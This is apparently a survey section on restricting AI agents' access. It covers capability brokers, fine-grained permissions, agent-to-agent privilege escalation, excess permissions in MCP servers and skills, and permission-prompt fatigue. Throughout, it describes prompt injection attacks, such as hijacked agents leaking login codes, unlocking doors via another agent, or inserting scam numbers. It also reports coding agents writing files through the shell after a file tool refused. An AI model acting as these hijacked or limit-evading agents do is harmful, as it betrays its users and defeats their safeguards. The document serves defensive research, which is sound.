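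A hijacked agent could still do some harm. It could enter a false arrival time or put a scammer's phone number in the event's title. In its reply, it could tell the user that the flight is cancelled and that they should call that number. If an attacker can see queries to the tracking service, the agent could also leak information through them, such as a sentence from Ana's messages if the query field accepts any text. Restricting the field to an airline code and a few digits would let it carry very little.

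If the user also wanted the agent to reply to Ana, the broker could add a capability to send one text to her number. A hijacked agent could misuse this capability, but only to text Ana. This limit fails if the attacker has taken over Ana's account.

### Fine-grained permissions in AC4A

A broker can enforce "one event on one day" only if the calendar app gives it a way to express that limit. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes a framework in which each application arranges its data in a hierarchy, such as years, months and days for a calendar. A permission combines a place in the hierarchy with an action, such as reading events in June 2026. When an agent makes a call, one function supplied by the application works out which permissions the call needs, and another subtracts those the user has already granted. AC4A allows the call only if none remain, and otherwise shows the user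 which permissions are missing.

Sharma and Grossman tested AC4A on a flight booking that used Outlook's calendar, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet. The agent started with no permissions and could not check the calendar for June until the user allowed it. That permission did not let it look at July or add an event on 29 June. Permission to read flight data let it search for flights, but it needed separate permissions to book the chosen flight and to read the credit card. The demonstration is good evidence that limits this fine can work on a realistic task. It is weak evidence of how well they withstand an attacker, because the researchers triggered the forbidden requests deliberately and report no attack success rates.

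AC4A's permissions are more like entries in an access list than capabilities, because the agent presents no reference and AC4A allows a call if any permission covers it. This makes revocation less certain. If a user has granted separate permissions for October and for the whole year, removing the October one leaves October readable.

AC4A's permissions also last until someone removes them. An agent with permission to change one event on a given date could later use it to delete another event on the same date. AC4A can't directly express a spending limit, such as purchases under $200. It also depends on application developers to describe their calls correctly. If a calendar's function reports that a call reads only January when it reads through mid-February, the agent gets the extra weeks and AC4A can't detect the error.

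### Expiry, use limits and saved state in Agent libOS

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) puts time and use limits in the capabilities themselves. Each capability records the resource it covers, the rights it grants, its issuer and its holder, and can also have an expiry time and a maximum number of uses. An agent can pass a capability on unchanged or narrowed. The system's operator can also set a ceiling for a whole task. Each request must then fall within both a capability and the ceiling, so a broad capability left over from earlier work doesn't widen the agent's access during a narrow task.

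Agents that run for days save their state and resume later. If the saved state includes a capability, restoring that state could bring back access the user has since revoked. Agent libOS checks restored capabilities against current ones and lets a revocation override the saved copy.

One-use capabilities have a similar problem when a connection fails just after the agent asks to add an event, because the broker may be unable to determine whether the calendar received the request. Agent libOS counts the capability as used and doesn't repeat the request automatically. The user may have to check whether the event was added, but won't end up with two events or, worse, two payments.

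In Zhang's tests, the system completed all 33 scripted tasks, with no unauthorised effects or wrongful refusals among 119 recorded effects. A simple wrapper without these checks allowed 20 unauthorised effects out of 29. When Zhang turned off only the rule that narrows the rights of copied processes, one unauthorised effect out of 120 got through. A real model then ran four kinds of workflow three times each, including a customer refund in which it had to ignore a planted instruction. All 12 runs were safe and completed the task.

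These results show that the code enforces its rules in the cases Zhang tried, but those cases used scripted plans rather than attackers who adapt. Zhang did not measure how much the checks slow an agent down. The system also runs as an ordinary program rather than as part of the operating system's core, so other software with the user's full rights can bypass it.

### Capabilities that end with a block of code

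*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an agent writes a short program instead of making tool calls one at a time, and a compiler checks the program before it runs. The agent writes in Scala 3, a programming language whose compiler can track which capabilities each piece of code holds. To use files, the program requests access to one folder for the length of a marked block of code. The compiler rejects any program that would keep the access after the block ends, for example by returning a function that opens a file later. Network access works the same way, with a list of permitted hosts. Access therefore ends when the block does, without a timer or manual revocation.

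The researchers treat the agent and its cloud model as possible attackers, as a broker for competing agents must. They trust the compiler, the software that runs the checked programs, a library of capabilities and, optionally, a model on the user's machine. Agents connect through MCP, so a provider doesn't have to rewrite its agent in Scala. An agent can also give a helper a subset of its capabilities, and the compiler rejects any helper code that exceeds them. The researchers have not fully evaluated this with several agents.

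For secret files, the system adds a form of information-flow control, a wrapper that lets a program process text without revealing it to the cloud model. In 131 trials with each of two models, no secrets appeared in the agent's output when the wrapper was on, while turning it off led to leaks in 2 trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 11 with MiniMax M2.5. These trials mainly test the wrapper, so they offer little evidence about how much short-lived capabilities help on their own.

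Agents performed about as well writing programs as they did making tool calls. On simulated customer service tasks, three models did 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points better with programs. On software repairs, MiniMax's success rate fell from 43.3% to 41.7%. In the customer service tests, the agents had to correct and resubmit at most 8% of their programs.

The researchers also used AgentDojo, a standard prompt injection test with banking, travel, Slack and office tasks. Only one of 1,926 attacks counted as a success, and in that case the agent had booked the right hotel but quoted a review recommending the attacker's. The researchers call the system's usefulness comparable on average to that of CaMeL, an earlier defence that tracks data while an agent's program runs, but results differed widely between tasks. With OpenAI's o4-mini-high, the agent completed 53% of office tasks, compared with 81%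 under CaMeL. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it completed 64% of travel tasks, compared with 1% under CaMeL.

The compiler can't check what happens inside other programs that the agent starts. Odersky and colleagues recommend allowing only specific safe commands and adding a conventional sandbox.

### Changing the scope during a task

During the flight errand, the agent may need access that nobody foresaw, for example if Ana's text reads "details in my email". *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets an agent's permissions change during a task, but treats increases and decreases differently.

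Progent checks each tool call against rules about the tool's name and inputs, and blocks any call that no rule allows. A rule might let the agent send Slack messages only to Alice. A language model writes the initial rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A logic solver then checks whether the proposed rules would permit any call that the current rules block. If they would, the change needs approval; otherwise it takes effect automatically. An injected instruction can trick the model into proposing a rule that lets the agent email an attacker, but that new permission would need approval before taking effect.

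The solver can't determine whether an increase in permissions is legitimate. In the researchers' example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. Alice asks for a summary of recent messages on Slack, which requires new permissions. One of those messages contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, which also requires a new permission. Both requests come from text in an email, and whoever approves increases has to tell them apart.

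With GPT-4o as the agent, Progent reduced the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. The approval step did not contribute to this reduction, because the researchers set the system to accept every increase in access, to imitate a careless user. With no updates, the initial rules reduced the rate to 2.5%. Refusing every increase was safer than accepting every one, and the rate fell to zero when a person reviewed the initial rules and each increase. Only 6% of updates were increases, so a reviewer would have had few to consider. With Claude Sonnet 4, which resisted most attacks unaided, Progent reduced the rate from 6.8% to 0.5%.

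On ASB, a second benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures involved hostile tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of tools the task needed. A user would have trouble spotting these too.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because its guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, it doesn't cover attacks on what an agent writes to the user, and hostile text could loosen the rules through an update. The May 2026 version of Progent requires approval for any loosening, so the last objection applies mainly when approval is automatic. Shi and colleagues accept that users can approve the wrong thing and that Progent doesn't control text replies. They add that it can't stop an attack that uses only the permissions the task needs, such as persuading a shopping agent to prefer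 one seller's product.

### How one agent can gain rights through another

So far this section has considered agents acting alone. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that can send each other requests. It defines privilege escalation as any action by an agent beyond the minimum that the user's request requires, and counts messages to other agents as actions.

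In one attack, a user installs a web search agent from a third party. This agent can't open the front door, but its hidden instructions tell it to ask the smart lock agent to do so before each search. The lock agent then unlocks the door. Checking each agent's own permissions doesn't catch this, because the lock agent is allowed to use the lock. Instructions on a web page can also make a search agent that has no hidden instructions send the same message.

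Android apps have had similar problems. An app without location permission could get the phone's location through the settings app, and two apps could pool their permissions, with one reading email credentials and the other sending them over the internet. Rival assistants could pool their permissions in the same way. Suppose a user lets one assistant read messages and another send texts. Neither can steal the login codes alone, but if the first is hijacked, it could ask the second to text a "reminder" containing the codes to the stranger's number.

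In a strict capability system, an agent making a request of another agent would have to supply the capabilities needed to carry it out. The first assistant couldn't do so here, because it has no capability to text the stranger's number. But the second assistant has its own capability to send texts, and a language model may well use that instead, just as the Tymshare compiler used its own permission. The broker therefore has to track where each request began.

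Ji and colleagues' system, SEAgent, tracks this and applies mandatory access control, which are rules that the system enforces and agents can't change. It labels each agent as trusted or unverified and each tool by its sensitivity, and it keeps a graph of how information moves between them during a request. One rule blocks any path from an unverified agent to a tool above the lowest sensitivity, even one that runs through trusted agents. In the door attack, the path runs from the search agent through the lock agent to the lock, so SEAgent prevents the lock from opening. SEAgent also stores each agent's history separately, so one agent can't read or alter another's.

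On AgentDojo, 39% of attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent and none succeeded against SEAgent. None succeeded against SEAgent on a second injection benchmark either. These benchmarks don't cover attacks between agents, for which the researchers rely on a case study of the door attack. When they measured how well groups of agents worked under SEAgent, they left the rules off because the simulated tools had no labels. The evidence that SEAgent can keep agents from exploiting each other is therefore thin.

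SEAgent wrongly blocked about 5% of tasks that needed three or more tools. In both cases, the agent had consulted Wikipedia, which was labeled unverified, before trying to record health data or book an appointment. In another test, which used SEAgent's memory component, the share of correct tool calls fell from 73% to 68% overall and from 74% to 50% in tasks with two tools. SEAgent also allows any action that no rule covers, whereas an agent in a capability system can do nothing without a grant.

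A broker could keep competing agents apart by giving each one its own capability list and stored history and by relaying all requests between them. It could then allow an action only if every agent in the chain of requests had the right to perform it. This rule would stop the login-code theft, because the first assistant can't text the stranger. It would also block much useful cooperation, since an agent usually asks another for help with something it can't do itself. The broker would therefore need specific exceptions, such as letting an assistant ask a taxi company's agent for a price but not for a booking.

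Agents can still influence each other through anything they share. One agent could write an instruction in a calendar event that another later reads. Two providers could also exchange data between their servers, which a broker on the phone cannot control.

The labels could also affect competition. If the platform owner labelled rival assistants unverified, SEAgent's rule would bar them from every tool above the lowest sensitivity, probably including those for text messages and payments.

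### Copied data and the choice of scope

Revoking a capability makes later requests fail, but it cannot retrieve messages the agent provider has already received, unsend a text or reverse a payment. Zhang states that Agent libOS's protections do not cover what a recipient does with data after delivery.

For reading, how much data a grant covers matters more than how long it lasts. An agent with ten minutes' access to the whole message store may be able to copy all of it, while one with a month's access to Ana's messages gets only hers. Expiry and use limits help more with actions, because a right to send texts remains a risk until it ends, even if the task is finished.

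Someone also has to choose the scope of the agent's permissions. Sharma and Grossman leave this decision outside AC4A, which only enforces the permissions it receives. In one optional mode, a language model creates whatever permissions the agent turns out to lack, but the researchers say this provides no security beyond a log. Shi and colleagues get much better results from rules written by a model, but their model writes the initial rules from the user's request alone, before it has seen any text an attacker could have written.

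A narrow grant can still go to the wrong person. Ji and colleagues showed this with an attack on CaMeL, which fixes the order of an agent's actions before the agent reads untrusted text. A homeowner asked the agent to give their daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. An attacker had added a different ID to the message, so the agent took the steps the homeowner wanted but gave the attacker access. A one-use capability to admit one person would have failed in the same way if the broker had taken the ID from that message. The broker should get recipients from the user, or from a source that strangers can't write to, such as the user's contacts.

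## How much more access do agents get than their tasks need?

Most agents that run on a computer start with all the permissions of the user's account, which is far more than any one task needs. Researchers have measured parts of this excess in different ways, so their figures can't be combined into a single rate. In one study of 68,312 add-on packages for agents, nearly 10% did something the user's request didn't call for. Narrowing permissions to fit each task need not make agents much less useful, but the best evidence for this comes from agents that nobody was trying to hijack.

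### Access used and access needed

Over-permissioning means giving an agent more access than its task needs. Let G be the set of operations the agent's permissions allow, U the operations it performs in one run, and N the operations the task requires. One can measure the excess as G \ U, the operations allowed but not used, or as G \ N, the operations allowed but not needed.

The first measure is easier to take, because a log shows what the agent used. But suppose an assistant on the flight errand can access all the user's messages and email, and reads 2,000 messages to find one flight number. All 2,000 count as justified under the first measure, but nearly all count as excess under the second. Access that goes unused in one run can also be needed in another, for instance if Ana's text refers to an email.

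One can estimate which permissions an ordinary program needs by reading its code, because a programmer wrote the steps in advance. An agent's model chooses its steps as it runs, and may choose different ones the next time it gets the same request. One way to find out whether an agent needs a permission is to repeat a task without it. *Aletheia* (2026) runs a coding agent with every permission that a project's rules request, then repeats the task with one permission removed from the sandbox. The instruction that requests the permission stays in place, so only the access changes. If the agent finds another way and the finished code still works, the agent didn't need the permission.

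Some tasks have no single smallest set of permissions. For example, an agent looking up a flight number that appears in both the user's messages and email needs access to only one of them, and neither permission includes the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) looked for such cases in the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish for their online services. It found them for 29.8–33.3% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, which gives apps access to Microsoft 365 data such as mail and calendars, and for 3.2% of Google tasks. The alternatives always allowed different operations, so the paper recommends showing them to whoever approves the access.

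An agent can also get too much access through a tool it needs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes between the tools an agent can see, the inputs it can give them, the amount of data they return and the authority it can pass to helpers. A message search that returns whole conversations gives the agent too much data, even if the task requires a search.

### The baseline from phone apps

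Researchers measured the same problem in phone apps long before there were agents. *Android Permissions Demystified* (Felt, Chin and colleagues, 2011) examined 940 Android apps, most of them popular free ones. At the time, Android required each app to declare its permissions, and users had to accept all of them to install it.

Google's documentation listed the required permissions for only 78 of the functions that apps could call. The researchers therefore modified Android to record every permission check and ran automated tests on its functions, which showed that 1,259 required permissions. Their tool, Stowaway, then identified the functions each app's code could call, listed every permission the app might need, and compared that list with the permissions it requested.

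About a third of the apps requested permissions they didn't need, and among the 795 apps whose calls Stowaway could fully trace, 32.7% did. Of the overprivileged apps, 56% had only one extra permission and 94% had four or fewer. The researchers checked 42 of the tool's warnings by hand and found that three were wrong.

Most of the errors that could be explained came from developers' confusion. For example, 81% of the apps that requested the camera permission unnecessarily took pictures by opening the phone's own camera app, which already had the permission. Developers also had a reason to request extra permissions from the start, because an update that added permissions would not install automatically.

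Stowaway compared the permissions an app requested with what its code could do, not with what the user wanted. By this standard, an app that uploads the user's contacts to an advertiser counts as needing access to contacts. The one-third figure therefore measures a narrower kind of excess access than the kind behind most concerns about agents.

### What agents can do by default

*Ring-0 by Default*, by Li and colleagues, uses documentation and source code to compare three command-line coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI) and two open platforms (OpenHands and AutoGPT). All five can use the network, keep memories between sessions and load packaged extensions. They can also read and write files and run shell commands, though AutoGPT offers these only partly or not by default.

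By default, the model's output runs with the user's full authority. G is then everything the user can do on the computer, which is even more than Full Disk Access gives an app such as Muse on a Mac. All five systems can sandbox the whole agent, and approval prompts can restrict it further, but neither lets the agent run a small or risky part of a task with fewer privileges than the rest.

The researchers also ran 13 experiments on the three coding agents. When an agent's file tool refused to write to a file, the agent could still write to it through the shell. Helper agents inherited the permissions of the agent that started them. The experiments tested whether limits hold and did not measure how often agents exceed them in ordinary use. Coding agents also have more reason to write files and run commands than an assistant that looks up flights.

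General-purpose agents need access to the user's account credentials, local files and third-party plugins. Pirch and colleagues examined four such agents, including OpenClaw, an open-source agent that handles email, calendars and other personal tasks, and IronClaw, which was designed with security as a main goal. In all four, the code that controls access to files ran with the same privileges as the code that processes incoming text.

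### MCP servers

MCP servers often run on the user's computer as ordinary programs, with the same rights as the agent that starts them. For *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) searched the code of 2,562 servers from an online directory for calls to sensitive functions. They found calls to network functions in 1,438 servers, system functions, such as those that start other programs, in 1,237, file functions in 613 and low-level memory functions in 25.

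The researchers describe these as threats, and later work cites the study as evidence that servers have excessive privileges. But the counts show only what access the code uses, not whether it needs that access. A web search server, for example, has to use the network. The code search also doesn't show whether a call it finds ever runs. Stronger evidence of excess is that nothing stops a server from using other functions, even ones its code doesn't contain today.

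### AgentBound

In *AgentBound*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) try to limit each MCP server to the access its code needs. They took 16 uses of agents described in research papers, such as software development and personal assistance, and matched the actions involved to Android permissions. They then compared the result with the macOS permission system, because most MCP servers run on desktop computers. They dropped permissions tied to phone hardware, such as body sensors, and merged similar ones, such as precise and approximate location. They also added desktop permissions for the clipboard, running programs and environment variables, which are settings that often hold the secret keys to online services.

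A language model with access to a server's code and documentation lists the permissions the server needs, choosing only from a fixed set and giving a reason for each. The researchers had GPT-5 mini write five drafts for each server, then had GPT-5 merge them. The merging mostly removed unnecessary permissions.

The list is still general and might show that a server reads files without showing which ones. When an agent first runs the server, the user chooses the folder or web address. AgentBound then starts the server in a container, an isolated environment that initially has no access, and adds only the access that both the list and the user allow. The server's code doesn't have to change.

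The researchers generated lists for 296 of the most popular servers. About 83% of the lists included outgoing network access, 80% reading environment variables, 74% reading files and 49% writing files. If the lists are right, about half of popular servers don't need to write files, yet an unrestricted server can change any file the user can.

The reported accuracy of 80.9% is based on only 21 permission lists. The researchers sent lists to the developers of 96 servers, and 74% did not reply. Developers accepted 17 lists and rejected four; the figure excludes another four that were still under discussion. No developer named a missing permission, though one pointed out that a server given permission to read files used only online services.

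In a second test, two of the researchers wrote their own permission lists for 48 servers. The generated lists matched theirs on 787 of 816 yes-or-no decisions, or about 96%. A high match rate is easy to reach here because most servers need few of the permissions, so "no" is usually the right answer. Only 28 of the 48 lists matched completely. Across the 29 differences, the model left out 23 permissions, which could break a server, and added six extra ones.

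Expense and delay are unlikely to be obstacles. Generating two permission lists for each of the 296 servers, one with AgentBound's permissions and one with Android's, cost $99.25, or about 17 cents per list. Writing a list by hand took about 20 minutes. The container added a few tenths of a second when a server started and less than a thousandth of a second to each operation afterwards.

In tests with malicious servers, AgentBound blocked a maps server that secretly contacted a different address. In another attack, the description of a server that tells the time contained instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency payments made through a second server. AgentBound could not stop this attack because no server exceeded its permissions.

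AgentBound shares Stowaway's main limitation because it also infers the necessary permissions from code. If a server's code uploads documents, an accurate permission list will include network access and reading files, whatever the user asked for. A developer or user has to notice when the list allows more than the task needs, and Wu and colleagues' user study found that people still give agents excessive permissions.

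### Agent skills

A skill is a folder of instructions, often with scripts, that teaches an agent a new task. When an agent loads a skill, the skill can direct it to use any access the agent already has. Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, studied 6,309 skills from two marketplaces. A language model read each skill and inferred what the skill could do, and an agent ran nearly all of them in a sandbox.

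| Type of access | MCP servers, from function calls (Li, Li and colleagues) | Popular MCP servers, from generated lists (Bühler and colleagues) | Skills, from a model's reading (Pandey and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 56% | 83% (outgoing) | 31% (outgoing) |
| Reading files | 24% (any file access) | 74% | 35% |
| Writing files | Included above | 49% | 31% |
| Running commands | 48% (with other system functions) | A small minority | 50% |
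| Credentials or environment variables | Not counted separately | 80% (environment variables) | 13% (credentials) |

The samples and methods differ, and the gap between 24% and 74% for files on MCP servers is a reason not to treat any of these figures as precise.

Half of the skills could run shell commands, but the researchers saw a shell in use for only about one in twelve. The rest may still need one, since each skill generally ran once and a single session covers few of the things a skill can do. The one-in-twelve figure is also unreliable, because some of the shell activity came from the test agent itself. When the researchers compared a smaller group of skills with control runs, the controls used the shell every time.

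Skill authors can list tools that the agent may use without asking. Of the 6,061 skills with readable settings, only 770 listed any. Of those lists, 59% left out something the skill could do, 39% included something it didn't appear to need, and 22% matched what the skill did. Some lists had both kinds of error. Android developers mostly requested too much, since an app couldn't use a permission it hadn't requested. A skill, however, can use tools it hasn't listed, so its author has little reason to make the list complete. Listing unneeded tools lets the agent use them without asking the user to confirm.

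Pandey and colleagues work for Metano Labs, which makes the scanner that produced these figures, and no outside party has evaluated the scanner. The researchers also left out the most popular skills and those nobody used, so the percentages don't describe the marketplaces as a whole.

The study describes what skills can do, but not whether a user's request calls for it. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) test this in *SkillScope*, counting an action as excessive if the request doesn't authorise it or if the task still succeeds without it. One skill, meant to chart the user's hours of focused work, also contained instructions for the agent to send the report to an outside Telegram account and collect the history of commands typed on the computer. Whether an action is excessive depends on the request. For example, a skill that analyses code may upload its report if the user asks for that, but not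 if the user wants a local summary.

SkillScope maps a skill's instructions and code, and picks out actions that don't fit its stated purpose. It then writes user requests that would lead to those actions, and runs the skill with and without the actions. A language model judges the results. Of 68,312 skills from the same two marketplaces, 6,590 (9.6%) took excessive actions. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, about 94% of the findings were correct. Of the skills with excessive actions, 55% ran unnecessary commands or code, and 45% collected or sent unnecessary data.

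This figure counts excessive actions, so it doesn't measure how much unneeded access agents have. The other 90% of skills can still direct an agent to use all of its access, and an attacker who hijacks the agent gets that access even if no skill normally uses it.

### Account tokens

Much of the data an agent needs is in online accounts. To give an agent access, a service usually issues a token under OAuth, a standard that lets people authorise an app without sharing their password. Each token has scopes, such as permission to create calendar events.

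*Beyond OAuth* (2026) argues that these scopes are too broad by design because they cover a type of operation rather than the particular one the user wants. For the flight errand, the assistant needs to add one event on one date, but a token for creating events lets it add any number on any date. Many tokens also work for anyone who holds them. *Beyond OAuth* proposes using the user's request to derive permissions that specify the operation and its inputs. *Authorization Architectures* cautions that the request can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt could produce a broader permission than the user intended.

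Models don't reliably choose the right permissions. On the AuthBench benchmark, coding agents often left out permissions they needed and included others they didn't, according to *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026). The paper also cites a study in which models tended to give helper agents too much access to the workspace. Training may help. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) trains agents to propose fewer unnecessary high-privilege actions. That reduces the access an agent uses, but a hijacker would still have whatever access the agent was given.

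### Do narrow permissions make agents fail?

The usual objection to narrow permissions is that they will block an agent halfway through a useful task. SkillScope tested two ways of restricting skills on 249 legitimate tasks. One simply removed the actions it had judged excessive, and agents then completed only 144 tasks (58%). Many of the removed actions were unnecessary for one request but essential for another.

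They then rewrote the skills so that each such action happened only if the user's request called for it. Agents completed all 249 tasks, and in 236 the output was equivalent to the original. Cases of excessive action fell from 472 to 54. The rewritten skills also worked in four commercial agents, including Claude Code and Cursor, where excessive actions fell by 86–90%.

The objection therefore holds for fixed restrictions but is much weaker against restrictions that change with the task. However, the rewritten skills rely on the agent's own model to decide whether a request calls for an action, and a hijacked model could ignore the condition. A broker would have to make that decision outside the model, and results for that approach are more mixed. SEAgent blocked some legitimate tasks, while Odersky and colleagues' short-lived capabilities hindered their agents little.

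*Permission Denied* (2026) describes a more direct test of the objection for coding agents. The operating system limits network access, file access and administrator rights, each at three levels of strictness, while the agent works through an existing benchmark. The agent isn't told about the limits. The test compares its success rate and the time and other resources it uses with those of an unrestricted agent, since an agent that works around a refusal may finish the task but take longer. *Authorization Architectures* recommends measuring wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users alongside the attacks a system prevents.

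## Can users protect themselves by answering permission prompts?

Permission prompts can protect users when they are rare and ask about something the user can judge, such as who is about to receive a message. They work badly as the main control on an agent. In phone studies, most people overlooked or misunderstood them, and users of one coding agent approve 97% of its prompts. In a 2026 experiment, paid testers stopped only about one dangerous command in seven. A broker should settle most requests through fixed rules or the user's own actions, and write the remaining prompts itself.

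### Four kinds of prompt

An installation prompt lists what an app may use. It appears before the app has done anything, so the user has to predict what the app will do for as long as they keep it. This is especially hard with an agent, which discovers what it needs only as it works. Wu and colleagues think these prompts could still suit some decisions, such as whether to connect an agent to an online account.

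A first-use prompt appears when an app first requests a type of data, as many macOS dialogs do. The user can see what the app is doing at that moment, but the answer usually covers later uses too. Someone who lets an assistant read messages for the flight errand has also let it read them next month for another purpose.

A prompt for each action requires much less foresight, because the user judges one step with its actual inputs. Windows comes close to this with its option to ask every time an agent requests access to personal folders. The drawback is the number of prompts, since even the flight errand has several steps.

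Before an agent starts a task, a plan prompt shows all the steps it intends to take. A plan such as "Search Ana's messages, look up the flight, add it to the calendar" is easy to check. But the user has to predict that the agent will follow the plan and that the plan will be sufficient. If Ana wrote in her message that the details are in an email, the agent needs a new plan. Approval also does little to stop a hijacked agent unless the broker enforces the plan by refusing any step outside it.

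### What phone users noticed and understood

In 2011, Android showed its all-or-nothing list of permissions on the last screen before installation. To find out whether this worked, Felt, Ha and colleagues (*Android Permissions*, 2012) surveyed 308 Android users and watched 25 others install apps on their own phones in a coffee shop. The 25 didn't know the study was about security.

One task was to install a coupon-finding app, and all the leading ones requested several permissions. Of the 24 people in the analysis, four (17%) looked at the list of permissions, ten knew about it but didn't look, and ten had never noticed it. In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked the last time they installed an app. Three of the ten who knew about the list said they used to read it but had stopped. The researchers suspected fatigue, since users saw these warnings for about 90% of apps.

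Survey respondents also answered three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allowed. Only eight of 302 got all three right, although the scoring was strict and about half of all answers were at least partly correct. Wording seems to have caused some of the errors. The permission to make phone calls appeared under the heading "Services that cost you money", and almost as many people thought it let an app charge their credit card (32%) as thought it let the app place calls (35%). On another question, more than a third believed that permission to read text messages also covered email.

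The warnings did help a minority. A fifth of the people in the coffee shop could describe cancelling an installation because of an app's permissions.

First-use prompts avoid the long list, but *Android Permissions Remystified* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2015) found a different problem with them. The researchers gave 36 people modified Android phones to use as their main phones for a week. The phones logged 27 million permission checks and occasionally took a screenshot when an app used one of 12 sensitive permissions, such as location or text messages. Afterwards, the researchers showed participants these screenshots, told them what the app had accessed and asked whether they would have prevented it.

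Thirty of the 36 participants would have blocked at least one request, and together they would have blocked 35% of the 423 requests they saw. About half of the requests they would have blocked seemed irrelevant to them given what the app did, and they objected to about a third because the data was private.

About three quarters of all permission checks happened when users had no sign that the app was running, often with the screen off. A person who allowed access to their location while looking at a map would not have known about later uses like these. Asking users every time would have been impractical because apps obtained sensitive data, mostly location, about 5,100 times per user per day, or once every 17 seconds.

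Participants gave these answers in hindsight, when refusing had no consequences. Real refusals might have broken apps they liked, so the 35% doesn't predict how often people would refuse a real prompt.

### What people let an agent share

To study how people decide for an agent, Wu and colleagues recruited 205 people in the US through Prolific, a site for research participants, and excluded two for invalid answers. Participants trained an imaginary personal assistant on a website made for the study. They saw requests the assistant might handle and the data a tool wanted, such as a passport number for a travel booking. For each piece of data, they chose "always share", "never share", or a yes or no that applied only this time. Each person answered 20 of these questions, covering areas such as travel, health and finance. In five of the 20, the assistant also requested data the task didn't need.

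The conditions encouraged caution. Participants first answered questions about how much they valued privacy, and every permission question included a warning that the agent or its tools might collect too much. Even so, only 3% never shared unnecessary data, and nobody made the right choice for every item. Fewer than a fifth were right on at least 90% of items. With sensitive data, participants often shared too little. When a task required a Social Security number, they withheld it about 46% of the time.

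Participants' decisions depended on the area of life, the type of data and the person. They chose "always share" for 56% of entertainment data but only 22% of financial data. Older participants chose it less often, and those more familiar with AI chose it more often. When the assistant mistakenly requested unnecessary data as well as necessary data, 79% of participants told it at least once never to share something, compared with 68% when it requested only necessary data.

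Participants also picked out the data they thought each task needed. They shared unnecessary items 78% of the time when they wrongly believed the task needed them, and 38% of the time when they recognised that it didn't. Better explanations of what a task needs would therefore help, but would not stop all oversharing.

### Predicting the user's answers

To reduce the number of prompts, the researchers tried to predict people's answers. They gave a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, each person's past decisions, age group, education, gender and attitudes to privacy and AI. They also gave it the most confident predictions from collaborative filtering, a technique that recommendation systems use to infer one person's preferences from those of similar people. The language model then made the final choice.

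The researchers used 7,563 "always" and "never" decisions from 181 participants. On questions they had held back, the model was right 85.1% of the time. Allowing everything would have been right 69% of the time, the share of "always" answers. For a user with no past decisions, the model was right 66.9% of the time, slightly worse than allowing everything. With decisions on one to four earlier requests, it was right 77.7% of the time.

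The model allowed 15.2% of the disclosures that users had refused and refused 14.8% of those they had allowed. In 100 requests with the study's mix of answers, it would make about five unwanted disclosures and ten unnecessary refusals. A user can correct a refusal after an interruption but can't take back a disclosure. An agent that makes dozens of requests a day would soon share something its user wanted to keep private.

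The model could leave doubtful cases to the user. Its accuracy rose to 94.4% when it decided only the requests it was most confident about, but these were about a quarter of the total. The user would still have to answer the other three quarters or so.

It also performed worst on some of the most sensitive data. Its accuracy was 59% for payment details and 62% for personal identification numbers, compared with 92% for calendar requests. Most of the errors on payment details were refusals. The model refused 87.5% of the payment details that users would have shared, so an assistant that relied on it could seldom complete a purchase without asking the user.

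Even a perfect version of the model would predict what a user would choose, not what a task needs, so it would overshare for users who overshare. Wu and colleagues present the model as a proof of concept and plan for it to run in the software around the agent. That software belongs to the agent provider, so with competing agents the model would have to run in the broker instead.

### Approval fatigue

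People who see many permission prompts stop paying attention to what they approve, a problem called approval fatigue. The most extensive data on this comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which by default used to ask before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and a later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%. However, users rejected 39% of the whole plans that Claude presented.

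Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Users may also reject a plan because they want the work done differently rather than because they noticed a danger. But the gap suggests that people think harder about a plan than about a single command.

Many users turn off the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users automatically approve everything in about 20% of sessions, and users give the agent more autonomy as they gain experience.

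Anthropic also measured attention to permission prompts in a controlled experiment. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

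The testers had nothing of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than developers working on real projects. The company was also arguing for a product that replaces prompts. These objections apply more to the 13.6% figure than to the decline during a session, because the conditions were equally artificial throughout. The decline is consistent with fatigue and with the earlier accounts from Android users who had stopped reading permissions.

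*How to Ask For Permission* (Felt, Egelman and colleagues, 2012) describes users' attention as a shared, limited resource, because people who get used to one warning also pay less attention to similar ones. On a device with several agents, one that asks constantly could make users careless about the others' requests. The broker therefore needs to limit the total number of prompts as well as the number from each agent.

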